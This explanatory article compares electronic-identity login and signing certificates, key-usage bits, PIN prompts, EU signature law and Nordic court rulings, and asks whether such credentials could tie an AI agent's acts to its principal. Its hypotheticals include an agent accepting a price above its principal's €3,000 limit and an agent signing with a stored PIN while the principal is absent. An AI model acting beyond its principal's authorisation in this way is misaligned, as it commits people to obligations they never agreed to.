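# Login certificates, signing certificates and AI agents: can electronic-identity credentials tie an agent's acts to an accountable person?

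## What are the two certificates on an electronic identity card?

An electronic identity card is a government-issued card with a chip that lets its holder prove who they are online and, in many countries, sign documents with legal effect. Some cards, including the Belgian and Estonian ones, have a separate digital certificate for each function, one for logging in and one for signing. Belgium offers both certificates to adults but at most the login certificate to children.

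The same division may be useful for AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering goods or filing forms, with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Suppose Ana, who lives in Belgium, tells her agent to hire someone to paint her flat for at most €3,000, and it finds a painter who will do the job for €2,900. Ana is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. Its operator, which runs the software, may be a separate company. To close the deal, the agent may have to log in to a booking site, accept a quotation and perhaps sign a contract. Which of these may it do in Ana's name, and how would the painter, who has never met her and sees only messages on a screen, know whether she agreed?

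One possible way to tie an AI agent's acts to an accountable person is to give the agent a credential that shows who it is and whom it acts for, but no power to sign. This is roughly how Belgium treats a ten-year-old. Whether it works for agents depends a good deal on what the two certificates do.

### Keys and certificates

Both certificates use public-key cryptography. The holder has two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone may see. The chip uses the private key and a message to compute a third number, the digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but nobody has a practical way to compute the private key from the public one.

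Small numbers can show how RSA, the scheme on Belgium's older cards, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the signer raises 4 to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, the signature is 16. To check it, the recipient cubes the signature and again keeps the remainder. Since 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, this returns the message. If someone had changed the message to "5", the check would fail. Anybody could forge this signature, because the private key can be worked out from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, chosen so that finding the factors is impractical. Real documents are also longer than "4", so software first reduces the document to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and the chip signs that. Changing even one comma in the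 document produces a different hash, so the old signature no longer matches.

The painter cannot tell from a public key alone whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a named holder and is meant for certain uses. The issuer's own signature also needs checking, so certificates are linked in a chain. The Belgian government's *Digital certificates* explains that a root authority belonging to the state vouches for an intermediate issuer, the "Citizen CA", which vouches for the certificate on each citizen's card. The relying party is whoever receives a login or a signature and decides whether to act on it, which in Ana's case is the booking site or the painter. The relying party's software follows the chain up to a root that it already trusts.

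Certipost's *Belgian Certificate Policy & Practice Statement for eID PKI infrastructure Citizen CA* (2020) explains how the right name gets onto the certificate. (Certipost is the company that runs the Citizen CA on the state's behalf, and a practice statement is an issuer's public account of how it works.) An official at the town hall checks the applicant's identity. The National Register, a service of the Interior Ministry, then requests the certificate. Certipost issues it, relying on the Register for the correctness of the personal data and checking only that the serial number is new. The card manufacturer generates the keys inside the card. The certificates stay suspended until the holder collects the card, and activating them requires a code from the holder combined with one from the authorities.

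The name in a Belgian certificate is about as reliable as the identity check at the counter, however strong the cryptography. That check can't be applied to an AI agent, which has no entry in a population register and no face to compare with a photograph.

Under Certipost's statement, relying parties must also check that the certificate is within its validity period and that nobody has suspended or revoked it. To have a certificate revoked, a citizen can go to the town hall or the police, or ring the DOCSTOP helpline at any hour. The relying party's check is the only part of the system meant to warn of a theft, so a painter who skips it may accept a signature made with a stolen card.

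### Logging in and signing

When Ana logs in to a government website, the site sends her card a new random number. She types her PIN, the chip signs the number with its private authentication key, and the site checks the answer against the public key in her authentication certificate. Only a chip holding that private key could have produced the answer, and because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier login can't be reused. This is called authentication, which means proving to a service, at one moment, that one holds a given identity. The login shows only that someone with Ana's card and PIN is at the other end at that moment. The random number has no content, so Ana doesn't agree to anything by letting her card sign it.

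Signing a contract uses the same kind of arithmetic as logging in, but with a different key and input. The chip signs the hash of the document, and the signature is kept with the document. Years later, a judge can check that Ana's signing key was applied to this exact text.

According to Certipost's statement, the authentication certificate is for accessing websites and other online content, and the signing certificate is for creating qualified electronic signatures. These are the EU's highest grade of electronic signature and have the same legal effect as handwritten ones.

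An authentication key can mathematically sign a document, because a hash and a random number are both strings of digits and the key works on either. (Engineers also keep the two keys apart because an attacker could get a login key to sign something its holder did not intend.) In the statement, the Citizen CA explains that security standards advise against using authentication certificates for signatures, and it therefore "declines all liability towards relying parties" whenever one is used to sign.

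That sentence covers only what the issuer owes to a relying party and leaves open what the holder owes. If Ana, or software with access to her card, "signed" the painter's contract with the login key, the painter would have no recourse against Certipost if something went wrong. The painter might still have a claim against Ana, but would have to prove her agreement by other means.

The Belgian authorities put much weight on the PIN for the signing key. SPF Intérieur's *Instructions générales relatives aux cartes d’identité électroniques de Belges* (2026), the Interior Ministry's manual for town halls, lists three requirements for a signature: a valid card, an activated signing certificate, and the PIN, which the holder must enter each time. According to the ministry, entering the PIN confirms that the signature is deliberate and that the signatory alone controls it. The second point echoes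 the EU requirement of sole control, under which the signatory must be able, with high confidence, to keep use of the signing key to themselves. "Confirms" seems too strong, because entering the PIN shows only that someone who knew it typed it, and people do sign things they have not read. The inference is reasonable when the card is in a reader on the holder's own desk, but weaker when software prepares the document and prompts for the PIN. The manual also describes a move, planned for 2026, to signing keys held on a central system instead of the card.

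Entering a PIN can also mean more than the division between the two certificates suggests. The Flemish town of Menen (2023) explains that when residents get new certificates, the official asks them to enter their PIN once for each certificate to test it, and that by doing so they accept the general terms and conditions. One of those certificates may well be the authentication certificate. In that case, the resident takes on obligations through an act that looks exactly like a login, because the surrounding rules give it that meaning. A login-only credential may therefore not be enough to keep an agent from committing its principal.

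### One PIN or two

A Belgian card has a single PIN for both keys. Estonia separates them at the keypad as well: the holder enters one code, PIN1, to log in and another, PIN2, to sign. (The Estonian cards fall under PBGB's *Certificate Policy for ID-1 format identity documents of the Republic of Estonia* (2025), issued by the country's Police and Border Guard Board and in force since 15 October 2025.)

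The difference would matter if Ana left her card in a reader and gave her agent the code. With an Estonian card and only PIN1, the agent could log in but not sign. With a Belgian card carrying both certificates, the agent could use the same code to log in to the booking site and to make a qualified signature. Having two certificates on one card therefore does not by itself let the holder delegate logging in without also delegating signing.

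The Belgian rules discourage people from lending their credentials. Officials must remind each citizen not to share the card and to keep the PIN secret from other people, and Certipost's statement obliges holders to prevent disclosure and unauthorised use of their private keys. The drafters were clearly thinking of relatives and thieves. Ana arguably discloses nothing by typing her PIN into her own agent, since software is not another person, but that argument is weak if an outside operator runs the agent, because the PIN then passes through a system that other people control.

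### Who gets which certificate

Certipost's 2020 statement, version 4.6, allots the certificates by age:

| Age of the holder | Authentication certificate | Signing certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | No | No |
| 6 to 17 | Yes | No |
| 18 and over | Yes | Yes |

These are the certificates available at each age, and holders may decline them. The statement allows for cards with one certificate or none, so a login-only card is not technically unusual, even for an adult.

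Version 5.0 of the statement, the Belgian government's *eID-Citizen CA Certificate Policy* of September 2024, keeps both the age table and the refusal of liability. It also adds the European standard that each certificate follows. The signing certificate falls under the policy for qualified certificates whose key is stored in an approved signing device, while the authentication certificate follows a general policy for certificates that are not qualified.

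Certipost's document does not cover every card now in use. SPF Intérieur names a different company, Zetes Confidens, as the certificate provider for the generation of cards introduced in 2021, and these certificates have their own repository. The two generations overlap. In *Where are the government issued certificates?*, a mailing-list thread for developers who work with the card, Wouter Verhelst told Last Piece (2025) that the first new cards went out in 2020 and that some certificates continued under the old root until 2021. More recently, older cards needing replacement certificates have received them under the new root. Verhelst advised accepting every currently valid root rather than guessing from the age of the card.

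The age limit appears to apply both before and after the change of provider. Hulshout's *Certificaten op de identiteitskaart vernieuwen of aanpassen*, a municipal help page, says that anyone under 18 at the time of applying gets only the authentication certificate and can activate the signing certificate at 18. This apparently does not happen automatically, so someone who turned 18 last month and has not yet been to the town hall may have full legal capacity to sign a contract but a card that cannot sign it. The absence of a signing certificate is therefore poor evidence that the holder lacks the right to sign.

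### The Kids-ID

Belgian children under 12 can have their own identity card, the Kids-ID. The current rules are in SPF Intérieur's *Instructions générales relatives aux documents d’identité électroniques pour enfants* (version of 30 April 2026). The card is optional, serves as an identity and travel document, and lasts three years, so a child who gets one at 11 may carry it until 14. From the age of six, it includes the identity certificate by default. Parents may decline the certificate when they apply or give it up later, and the price is the same either way. The ministry suggests that children could use the card to browse and chat online more safely, and that it might one day also serve as a library or sports club card.

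The Kids-ID never carries an active signing certificate because, according to the ministry, children under 12 cannot validly sign documents. The state therefore does not give them a tool for producing signatures that would look valid but have no legal effect. However, the signing certificate is withheld until 18, the age of majority, and the table in the practice statement sets this limit for teenagers without giving a reason.

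The Kids-ID is an incomplete model for AI agents. The child's certificate names the child, who logs in to their own account, whereas Ana's agent would log in to Ana's account. The agent's credential would have to identify both the agent and Ana and state the relation between them, which no Belgian certificate for children does.

A login with a Kids-ID also doesn't prove that the child was at the keyboard. The card manufacturer posts the code to the child's home address, and a parent takes the letter to the town hall, with or without the child, to activate the card. The official is supposed to stress to the parents that the child should learn to keep the code secret, but the parent of a six-year-old probably often holds both the card and the code. The certificate then links the login to the child's identity, which may be all that a library needs, but it is little evidence of who decided to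 log in.

Belgium's ministries give different starting ages for children's certificates. The Interior Ministry's instructions set the age at six, and its application form offers parents the certificate for children from that age (SPF Intérieur, 2026). FPS Foreign Affairs' *Identity card for Belgians living abroad* describes activation for online identification only from age 12, with the child present. In an undated and apparently older notice, the same ministry states that certificates "can no longer be activated" for children under 12, and that from that age children must enter the code themselves.

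The most likely explanation is that the two ministries are describing different groups. Both Foreign Ministry texts address families who deal with a consulate. According to the Interior Ministry's manual on adult cards, most identity cards of Belgians abroad come without certificates, and an official has to create them separately if the holder wants them. A later starting age for consular cards would fit that practice. However, neither ministry gives this explanation, and the Foreign Ministry's page also allows activation at 12 in a Belgian municipality, which makes the distinction less clear. For a child living in Belgium, the Interior Ministry's rule is the safer guide because town halls follow that ministry's instructions.

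### Attribution, authorisation and accountability

Suppose Ana's agent has a login-only credential, which identifies the agent and shows that it acts for Ana but gives it no power to sign. The painter receives a message through the booking site accepting the price of €2,900.

The credential helps the painter find out where the message came from, because the site can check the login against the certificate and keep a record of it. Attribution means establishing from evidence which agent acted and for which principal. How secure the attribution is depends on who checked the identities at the start and who could have used the key since.

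Authorisation is Ana's own decision to permit the act. She told the agent to hire a painter for at most €3,000, so she has authorised a booking at €2,900, assuming the job is the one she had in mind. If the agent accepts €3,400 instead, the login still succeeds, the record looks the same and attribution is just as good, but Ana has not authorised the booking. The painter cannot tell, because the €3,000 limit exists only in Ana's instruction to her agent.

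The booking site may well have let the agent press "accept" at either price. That is an access permission, a setting in a computer system, which people often also call authorisation. Here we use the word only for what Ana decided, because the difficult cases are those in which the system allowed something she had not.

A person can also authorise an act without leaving much proof of it. If the agent had accepted the €2,900 from an anonymous e-mail account, Ana would have authorised the booking, but the painter would have little evidence of this if she later denied it.

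Accountability means having to answer for an act, legally or otherwise. Knowing whose agent accepted €3,400 tells the painter whom to contact first, but it does not settle who bears the €400 above Ana's limit. Ana might bear it if the law protects a painter who reasonably relied on what the agent said. The operator might bear it if its software failed to follow a clear instruction. Or the painter might have to absorb the loss.

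The Kids-ID shows that a credential can identify an actor without identifying who is accountable for the actor's conduct. The parents' names and an emergency telephone number are printed on the card, but the ministry lists both among the details visible only to the eye. A website that reads the chip therefore gets the child's name but no information about the adults who might have to answer for what the child does there.

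## Why keep the login key apart from the signing key?

Logging in and signing use the same arithmetic, so if Ana's card had only one key, a dishonest website could turn one of her logins into her signature on a contract. A second key stops this attack, as long as the recipient of a signature checks which key made it.

### One calculation, two purposes

Engineers call the card login described earlier a challenge-response protocol. The site's random number is the challenge, and the card's signature on it is the response.

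When Ana signs a contract, the card receives the contract's hash instead. The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, however long the document is. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 hash, so a signature on the hash can stand for a signature on the document. The output also looks random, so a hash and a login challenge look alike.

In *PKCS #11 RSA signature with OpenSC and Gemalto eToken 5110*, a guide by the software vendor eID Easy, the USB token used for signing receives only a hash, not the document. The user converts an already computed 64-character hash to 32 bytes and passes these to the token, which signs them. If a login page supplied 32 random bytes instead, the token would sign those in the same way.

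### How a login becomes a signature

Suppose that Ana's card has a single key, and that her login software passes each challenge straight to the card. She is still comparing quotations when a dishonest booking site decides to close the deal for her. With the toy RSA key from earlier (public key 33 and 3, private key 7), the attack goes as follows:

1. The site writes a contract in which Ana hires the painter for €2,900, and computes its hash. Say the hash is 4.
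2. Ana opens the login page, and the site sends her card the "random" challenge 4.
3. Ana types her PIN, as she does at every login. The card raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16.
4. The site logs her in as usual and attaches the 16 to the contract.
5. The painter's software cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the contract's hash, so the signature is valid.

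Ana has now "signed" a contract she has never seen, although nobody broke the cryptography or stole her PIN. She would struggle to prove what happened, because her card would have produced the same signature, 16, if she had signed on purpose.

Having the login software hash the challenge before passing it on doesn't help if the site may send a challenge of any length, because the site can send the contract itself and let Ana's software hash it. In real signature formats, the card usually signs the hash of a small record that contains the contract's hash and some other details. The site can prepare that record too, because nothing in it is secret.

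An AI agent would give dishonest sites more chances to try this. Ana might log in to a booking site twice a year, while an agent comparing painters could log in to twenty sites in an afternoon.

ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI); Certificate Profiles; Part 2* (2025), a draft from the European telecommunications standards body, warns that people can sign commitments unintentionally if they do not fully control or trust the environment in which they use their keys. It gives two examples, "badly formed authentication exchanges" and rogue software. The booking site's trick is an example of the first.

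### What a context string prevents

Modern login protocols block the trick by having the card sign more than the site's challenge. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, has an option for logging in with a certificate. Ana's software joins 64 space characters, the fixed text "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify", a zero byte and a hash of the messages the two sides exchanged so far. It hashes this string, and the card signs the resulting hash.

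The fixed text is a context string, which marks the signature as part of a login. The site can influence only the last part of the input, and even there it has to contend with a random number chosen by Ana's software. To reuse her login, it would need a contract with the same hash as a string that starts with 64 spaces and those words, and it has no practical way to find one. (The spaces are there because, in earlier versions of the protocol, an attacker could choose the first 32 bytes of a message that a server signed.)

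One key might be enough if every protocol worked like this, but Ana can't inspect the protocols her card uses, and a single old or badly designed login system would expose the key to misuse. With a separate login key, the dishonest site can still get a signature on the contract's hash, but that signature matches only her authentication certificate, so the painter's software can detect that it came from the wrong key.

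The second key can also help if the software on Ana's computer is malicious. That software adds the context string and the card receives only the final hash, so a malicious program could leave the string out and send the card a contract's hash. If it used the login key, the resulting signature would again match only the authentication certificate.

However, the program could make the card use the signing key instead. On a Belgian card, where both keys share a PIN, the PIN Ana typed to log in would also authorise a qualified signature. On an Estonian card, the program would have to trick her into typing PIN2, the separate signing PIN. Separate keys therefore protect well against a dishonest website, but only weakly against a dishonest program unless each key has its own PIN.

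Issuing two certificates for the same key would not help either. The site could take the signature from Ana's login and present it with her signing certificate, and the signature would still verify. ETSI therefore recommends using each signing key with only one certificate. It also recommends keeping signing keys only in adequately controlled and trustworthy environments. A home computer on which an AI agent opens web pages and runs programs may not qualify.

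### The key-usage bits

A relying party can tell the keys apart by their certificates. These follow the X.509 format, which has a key usage field of nine bits that the issuer switches on or off. The digitalSignature bit is for logins, and the nonRepudiation bit is for contracts. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), a standard better known as RFC 5280, defines the version of X.509 used on the internet.

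An issuer sets digitalSignature if relying parties will use the public key to check signatures that authenticate someone, or that show where data came from or that nobody has altered it. It sets nonRepudiation if the signatures are meant to protect against the signer "falsely denying some action". According to Cooper, a reliable third party may determine in a later dispute whether the signed data is authentic.

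The names are confusing, because a signature on a document does not always require nonRepudiation. If the signature only shows where the document came from, digitalSignature is enough, as it is for a login. *Standard X.509 v3 Certificate Extension Reference*, a manual from the software company Red Hat, lists digitalSignature for both login certificates and certificates used to sign e-mail. It lists nonRepudiation for only some e-mail certificates, and with a warning.

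Later editions of X.509 renamed the second bit contentCommitment. RFC 5280 kept the old name to avoid disrupting existing software, and ETSI treats the two names as equivalent. The new name is better because it describes what the signer does rather than what she can later deny. But the issuer sets the bit when it creates the certificate, which may be years before Ana sees the painter's contract. The bit can therefore record what the key is for, but not whether Ana committed herself to a particular text.

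Standards writers have gone back and forth on whether one key may have both bits. The strict rule came first, in *Qualified Certificates Profile* (Santesson, 2001), or RFC 3039, a standard for certificates that identify people under signature laws. An issuer that set nonRepudiation was to set no other bit, because combining bits might have security implications.

Three years later, RFC 3739 replaced that document and dropped the rule. Santesson, Nystrom and Polk (2004), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure*, explain that they removed some constraints on key usage to make the standard more broadly applicable. They left any further limits to local policy and law. They kept the security warning, but said that applications validating signatures should determine whether a given combination was appropriate for their use.

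This shifted work from a few issuers to very many relying parties, who are arguably worse placed to do it. The painter's software can detect that a key has both bits, but it cannot tell which login systems Ana has used the key with. The sample certificate at the back of the 2004 document sets nonRepudiation alone, so Santesson and colleagues probably still didn't think mixing was a good idea. RFC 5280 is similarly permissive. It warns that combining nonRepudiation with other bits may have security implications, depending on the context, but it doesn't forbid any combination.

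ETSI's draft is stricter. It allows six settings and says which of them an issuer may use for a certificate that backs signed agreements:

| Type | nonRepudiation | digitalSignature | Encryption or key agreement | May back a signed agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes (preferred) |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | No | No | Yes | No |
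| F | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A signing credential should be type A, and a login-only credential would naturally be type C. Types B and F are legal but leave the holder vulnerable to the booking site's trick.

The draft dates from March 2025. A 2025 EU regulation (EUR-Lex) refers to the next version, 2.4.1. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), lists version 2.5.1 as valid from 1 September 2026.

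Some issuers have been slow to adopt the preferred type A. According to DigiCert's *eIDAS Qualified Key Usages*, the company switched its main types of qualified certificate to nonRepudiation alone on 28 October 2021, more than twenty years after RFC 3039 recommended it. Belgium's Certipost lists both RFC 5280 and RFC 3739 among the standards it implements, and specifies the exact key usage bits for citizens' certificates in a separate technical document.

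### Asking for the PIN at each signature

Key-usage bits are meant for the relying party's software, and the holder normally never sees them. But she may notice how often she has to type her PIN. A card can accept one PIN entry for a whole session of logins but require a new one before each signature, so that each signature takes a separate act.

The Belgian card appears to work this way. The Interior Ministry's manual requires the holder to enter the PIN each time she signs, and the card itself seems to enforce the rule. According to a code comment in the Belgian card driver of OpenSC, a free software package for smart cards, the signing key needs a PIN check before it can make a signature. The comment lists this among the card's peculiarities, so the login key presumably has no such requirement.

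The comment doesn't explicitly rule out two signatures after one check, but the comment and the manual together most likely mean that each signature needs a fresh check. The driver covers an older generation of cards. ANSSI (2025), the French cybersecurity agency, has certified that a newer version of the card's software, BELPIC V1.8, meets European security profiles for signature-creation devices. The certification is good evidence that the key is hard to extract, but weaker evidence of who is typing the PIN.

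Other systems have similar rules. The US government's staff card, known as PIV, has a "PIN Always" setting for its signing key. Programs that use smart cards through PKCS #11, a standard interface, can mark a key as requiring authentication at every use. In *Support the new key object attributes in PKCS #11 v2.20*, a feature request for Mozilla's security software, wtc says European users wanted to be asked for their password at every signature but not at every login.

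But a card can check only that it has received the right PIN, not whether a person just typed it or a program stored it ten minutes ago. HID Global's *PIN Caching for "PIN Always" Private Keys* describes an option in the company's software for PIV cards that stores the PIN once the user has entered it, then asks only for a click to confirm each later signature. HID Global argues that the click preserves the explicit user action that non-repudiation requires, and that the option complies with US government guidance.

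Another product, described in DigiCert's *Why am I asked for my SafeNet token PIN*, asks for the PIN at every use of a qualified certificate by default. The prompt interferes with signing documents in batches, so the page explains how to turn it off in the Windows registry. A developer on a mailing list run by OASIS, the body that maintains PKCS #11, says some devices mark a key as always requiring authentication when this is not strictly true.

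These conveniences are reasonable for someone with two hundred invoices to sign, but they remove most of the protection when an AI agent uses the card. If Ana's agent can read the stored PIN or click "confirm", the card will receive a correct PIN before every signature, even though she may not be involved in any of them. According to Certipost's statement, repeated wrong PINs block the private key. That stops a thief who is guessing the PIN, but not software that already has it.

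Requiring a PIN for each signature is thus a safeguard only if a person has to enter it. A card reader with its own keypad, which sends the PIN directly to the card, would come closer to ensuring this than an on-screen window that the agent can operate. Even then, Ana would have to trust that the document on her screen is the one whose hash went to the card.

### Why "non-repudiation" claims too much

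In *Ten Risks of PKI* (2000), Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier pointed out that "non-repudiation" in academic cryptography means only that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. They objected that vendors used the term to claim much more: that a person is answerable for whatever her key signs, no matter who was at the keyboard or whether a virus did the signing. They compared this unfavourably with credit-card purchases by post or telephone, where a customer could dispute a charge and the merchant had to prove that she had made it.

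Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli reached a similar view from the legal side in *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment* (2000). People have always been able to disown a paper signature because it was forged, or because it was genuine but obtained by fraud or improper pressure. The technical notion of non-repudiation would take away that right, or at least make the supposed signer prove her case. McCullagh and Caelli thought this unjustified as long as people had to sign on computers they could not trust.

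If the painter's software accepts Ana's signature, somebody or something applied her private key to the hash of this contract. The key can't leave the chip on her card, and the card requires a PIN, so her card must have been used and must have received the right PIN. The signature doesn't show whether Ana entered the PIN herself, knew that she was signing, had read the contract or meant to agree to it. Her agent could produce the same signature even if none of these were true.

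The problem is visible even in the standards. According to Santesson, both the holder and the relying party should make sure that the private key is used only with the holder's consent. Ana can try to do this, but the painter can't, because he receives only a file with a signature attached.

The critics are right about what the mathematics proves, but "It must have been malware" is an easy excuse and hard to disprove, and the painter would gain little from a signature that Ana could escape just by saying it. A separate key and a PIN prompt for each signature make accidental signatures less likely, so a signature made under those conditions is better evidence than a login. Some doubt remains, and the law has rules about who bears it.

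### The relying party has to refuse the wrong certificate

Suppose Ana's agent has a login-only credential and uses its key to sign the painter's contract. Neither the key nor the card prevents this. The signature matches the public key, the chain of certificates leads to a trusted root, and nobody has revoked any of the certificates. A program that makes only these checks will show the signature as valid.

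To catch the problem, the painter's software has to check the certificate's purpose. It can read the key-usage bits and reject any contract whose certificate lacks nonRepudiation. For Belgian citizens' certificates, it can also read a policy number that identifies the type. In Certipost's 2020 statement, signing certificates under the most recent root have the number 2.16.56.12.1.1.2.1, and authentication certificates have 2.16.56.12.1.1.2.2. Only the last digit differs, so a person reading the certificate details could easily miss the difference.

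There may be good reason for some software to accept the login key. If the agent e-mails "We accept €2,900" and signs the message with a key marked digitalSignature, a mail program that follows Red Hat's list can properly report the signature as valid. The signature shows where the message came from, which is one purpose of the digitalSignature bit. But the painter may well take the same report to mean that Ana has signed an agreement.

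He also has little incentive to look more closely. He wants the job, and rejecting the signature means going back to Ana and perhaps losing her to a competitor. Accepting it hurts him only if she later denies the agreement, by which time he may have painted the flat. Certipost will not cover his loss. A login-only credential for agents would therefore need relying-party software that by default rejects contracts signed with it, so that the decision doesn't depend on a painter reading certificate fields.

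## What does the law infer from a valid signature?

Suppose the painter sues Ana for €2,900, and she tells the court that she never signed his contract. EU law determines the signature's grade, but national law determines most of what a court may conclude from it. The supreme courts of Sweden, Norway and Denmark have all ruled on loans that somebody took out with another person's electronic identity. They have mostly spared people whose credentials were stolen, but have often held liable those who gave their credentials to a partner or an acquaintance. If Ana gave her agent her card and PIN, she is more likely to be held liable than a theft victim.

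### Simple, advanced and qualified signatures

*Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as eIDAS, defines three grades of electronic signature. The lowest, usually called a simple signature, is any electronic data that goes with other data and that the signatory uses to sign. A name typed under an e-mail can be enough.

An advanced signature must also meet the four conditions of Article 26:

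1. It has a unique link to the signatory.
2. It can identify the signatory.
3. The signatory created it with data (in practice, a private key) that they can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control.
4. Its link to the signed data makes any later change detectable.

Ana's signing key produces a qualified signature, which is an advanced signature created by an approved signing device and based on a qualified certificate.

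Article 25 gives only a qualified signature the effect of a handwritten one, but it also forbids courts to reject an electronic signature as evidence solely because it is electronic or not qualified. If Ana's agent signs the painter's contract with her login key, the signature is not qualified, but the painter can still submit it as evidence. He might also argue that it is an advanced signature, because a key locked in a chip can meet all four conditions. Ana could answer that nobody used the key "to sign", since its certificate is for logging in. The judge would then have to decide what she meant, with the certificate as one piece of evidence among others.

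Even a qualified signature doesn't prove that a valid contract exists. Under Article 2(3), eIDAS doesn't affect national law on the conclusion and validity of contracts, so Ana could still plead fraud or incapacity.

### Only a natural person can sign

The regulation defines a signatory as "a natural person who creates an electronic signature", so neither an AI agent nor a company that operates one can be a signatory. When an agent uses Ana's key, either Ana has signed, using the agent as her tool, or there is no signatory.

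Treating the agent as a tool seems right if Ana reads the contract and tells the agent to sign that file. It is much harder to defend if the agent found the painter, agreed the price and signed while she was asleep. The regulation, which dates from 2014, has no rule for telling these cases apart.

Ana doesn't have sole control of a key whose PIN her agent knows, but she may still meet the sole-control condition, because it concerns what the signatory *can* do with the key. On a lenient reading, she meets it if the card and PIN allowed her to keep the key to herself, even if she chose not to. On a strict reading, the condition fails as soon as she shares the PIN.

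Article 32, on validation, gives the strict reading some support, because it requires that the signature met the conditions of Article 26 at the time of signing. But it also presumes compliance if the validation follows recognised standards. No software can check who knows Ana's PIN, so the painter's program will report a valid qualified signature whoever knows it.

The strict reading would also have an odd result. Ana could downgrade her own signature by proving that she had broken the rules on keeping her PIN secret. Courts would probably resist that. Even if they accepted it, the painter would still have a signature of a lower grade, and a painting job normally needs no particular form. The downgrade would matter more for contracts that the law requires in writing. (The test is different again when a provider keeps the key on a server, which the next section takes up.)

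### Seals for organisations

A legal person uses an electronic seal rather than a signature to show where data came from and that nobody has altered it. A company can have a server seal ten thousand invoices overnight with no one present. Article 36 requires the creator of an advanced seal to have control of the key, but not sole control, which is required for an advanced signature.

Under Article 35, a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and that its stated origin is correct, but not that anyone agreed to the content. If a company seals an offer, the recipient can presume that the offer came from the company, but whether the offer binds the company depends on the ordinary rules about who may act for the company.

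This is close to what an AI agent's credential would need, because a machine can apply the seal without implying that a person was present. A company that operates agents could seal their messages, giving the painter good evidence that "We accept €2,900" came from the operator's system. But the seal would name the operator, and Ana cannot have one because she is a natural person, so the painter would need something else to connect the message to her.

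EU law also treats seals and signatures differently as evidence. The regulation itself creates the presumption for a qualified seal. It gives a qualified signature only the same legal effect as a handwritten one, so a court has to look to national law for what a handwritten signature proves and who bears the burden of proving it.

### Denying a qualified signature

In Germany, someone who relies on a signed paper document normally has to prove that the signature is genuine if the other side denies it. Once the signature is established as genuine, the document is full proof that the signer made the statements in it. According to the law firm Erdem & Erdem, section 371a of the German Code of Civil Procedure extends the rules on private documents to electronic documents with a qualified signature.

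The section also makes a qualified signature harder to deny than one on paper. If it passes validation, it is prima facie evidence of authenticity, and Docusign, which sells signing software, explains that the other side can refute it only with facts. Those facts must raise serious doubt that the person responsible for the key made the declaration. The mere possibility of malware is not enough. A report made the day before the signing that the card had been stolen, or a forensic examination that found malware on the computer, would be much stronger evidence.

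The agent's log may be unusually good evidence for Ana. If it records that the software entered the PIN at 3.12 a.m., while she was on a flight, a judge could well doubt that she made the declaration. But the log would also prove that the agent had her PIN, and the painter would then argue instead that the agent signed for her.

Swedish case law reaches a similar position. In *T 435-17* (2017), Sweden's Supreme Court (Högsta domstolen) considered the case of a woman who denied having borrowed SEK 30,000 online from the lender 4Finance. The money had gone into her account and then on to her son's. The court treated whether somebody had used her electronic signature and who had used it as separate questions, although a paper signature combines them.

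The lender has to prove that somebody used the signature, which it can usually do by showing that its system meets the standard for an advanced signature and that nothing suggests a technical fault at the time. The holder must then make it at least plausible that somebody else used the signature without permission. This burden is lighter than full proof, but it reverses the rule for paper, where the creditor has to show that a disputed signature is genuine. The court's reasons were mostly practical. The holder controls the code, knows whether she has ever given it to anyone, and is the one likely to notice something wrong with her computer.

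The woman failed. She had sworn that only she had access to her bank's code device and that she had told nobody the code, which ruled out the most ordinary explanation. She had made only vague reports of a fraud to the police and the bank. She produced e-mails from somebody posing as a 4Finance employee, but there was no concrete evidence of a virus or of tampering with her computer.

She also argued that the device was for logging in to her internet bank and could not make signatures. The lender replied that identifying herself through the bank was equivalent to signing. The court agreed with the lender because the technique used for the loan matched the one for creating an advanced signature. A credential that its holder thinks of as a login can therefore commit her to a loan. Nothing in the judgment suggests that her credential carried a mark like the one in a Belgian authentication certificate,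 so a court might decide differently if the lender ignored such a mark when it could have read it.

### Credentials taken without permission

NemID, Denmark's former national eID, combined a user name, a password and a printed card of one-time codes. In February 2021, the Danish Supreme Court ruled on the case of a woman whose partner had taken the card from her purse and photographed it (Højesteret, 2021). Her user name and password had been stored on the family's tablet for more than a year. He borrowed from two banks in her name, deleted the lenders' messages from her digital mailbox, and temporarily switched her registered payment account to his own. The banks argued that she had been careless, but the court held that she owed them nothing, either under the loan contracts or as damages.

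A Norwegian holder was more careless and still did not have to pay. *HR-2020-2021-A* (2020), a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Høyesterett), concerned a man who kept the code device for his BankID, an eID run by the banks, in an unlocked cupboard at one of the fast-food shops he ran. While he was on holiday, an acquaintance and the acquaintance's spouse used his BankID to borrow NOK 100,995, about €11,000 at the time. Nobody could establish how the couple had learned his password.

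The judges thought he should have locked the device away or taken it with him. But the lender, a professional, had approved a large loan the same day based on BankID alone, and further checks would very likely have exposed the fraud. It bore the loss because it had knowingly chosen a risky way of working. It also had to pay about NOK 1.25 million in legal costs, roughly twelve times the loan.

Trickery is harder to classify because the victim hands over the credentials. In November 2021, Højesteret (2021) considered the case of a Danish couple who had texted their NemID details to a man posing as a police officer. The next day, somebody borrowed DKK 62,000 in their names. The court did not hold them to the loan because they had believed the details were for a police investigation. It repeated the view of a 2004 expert report that merely giving someone a private key and its code is hardly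 enough to bind the holder.

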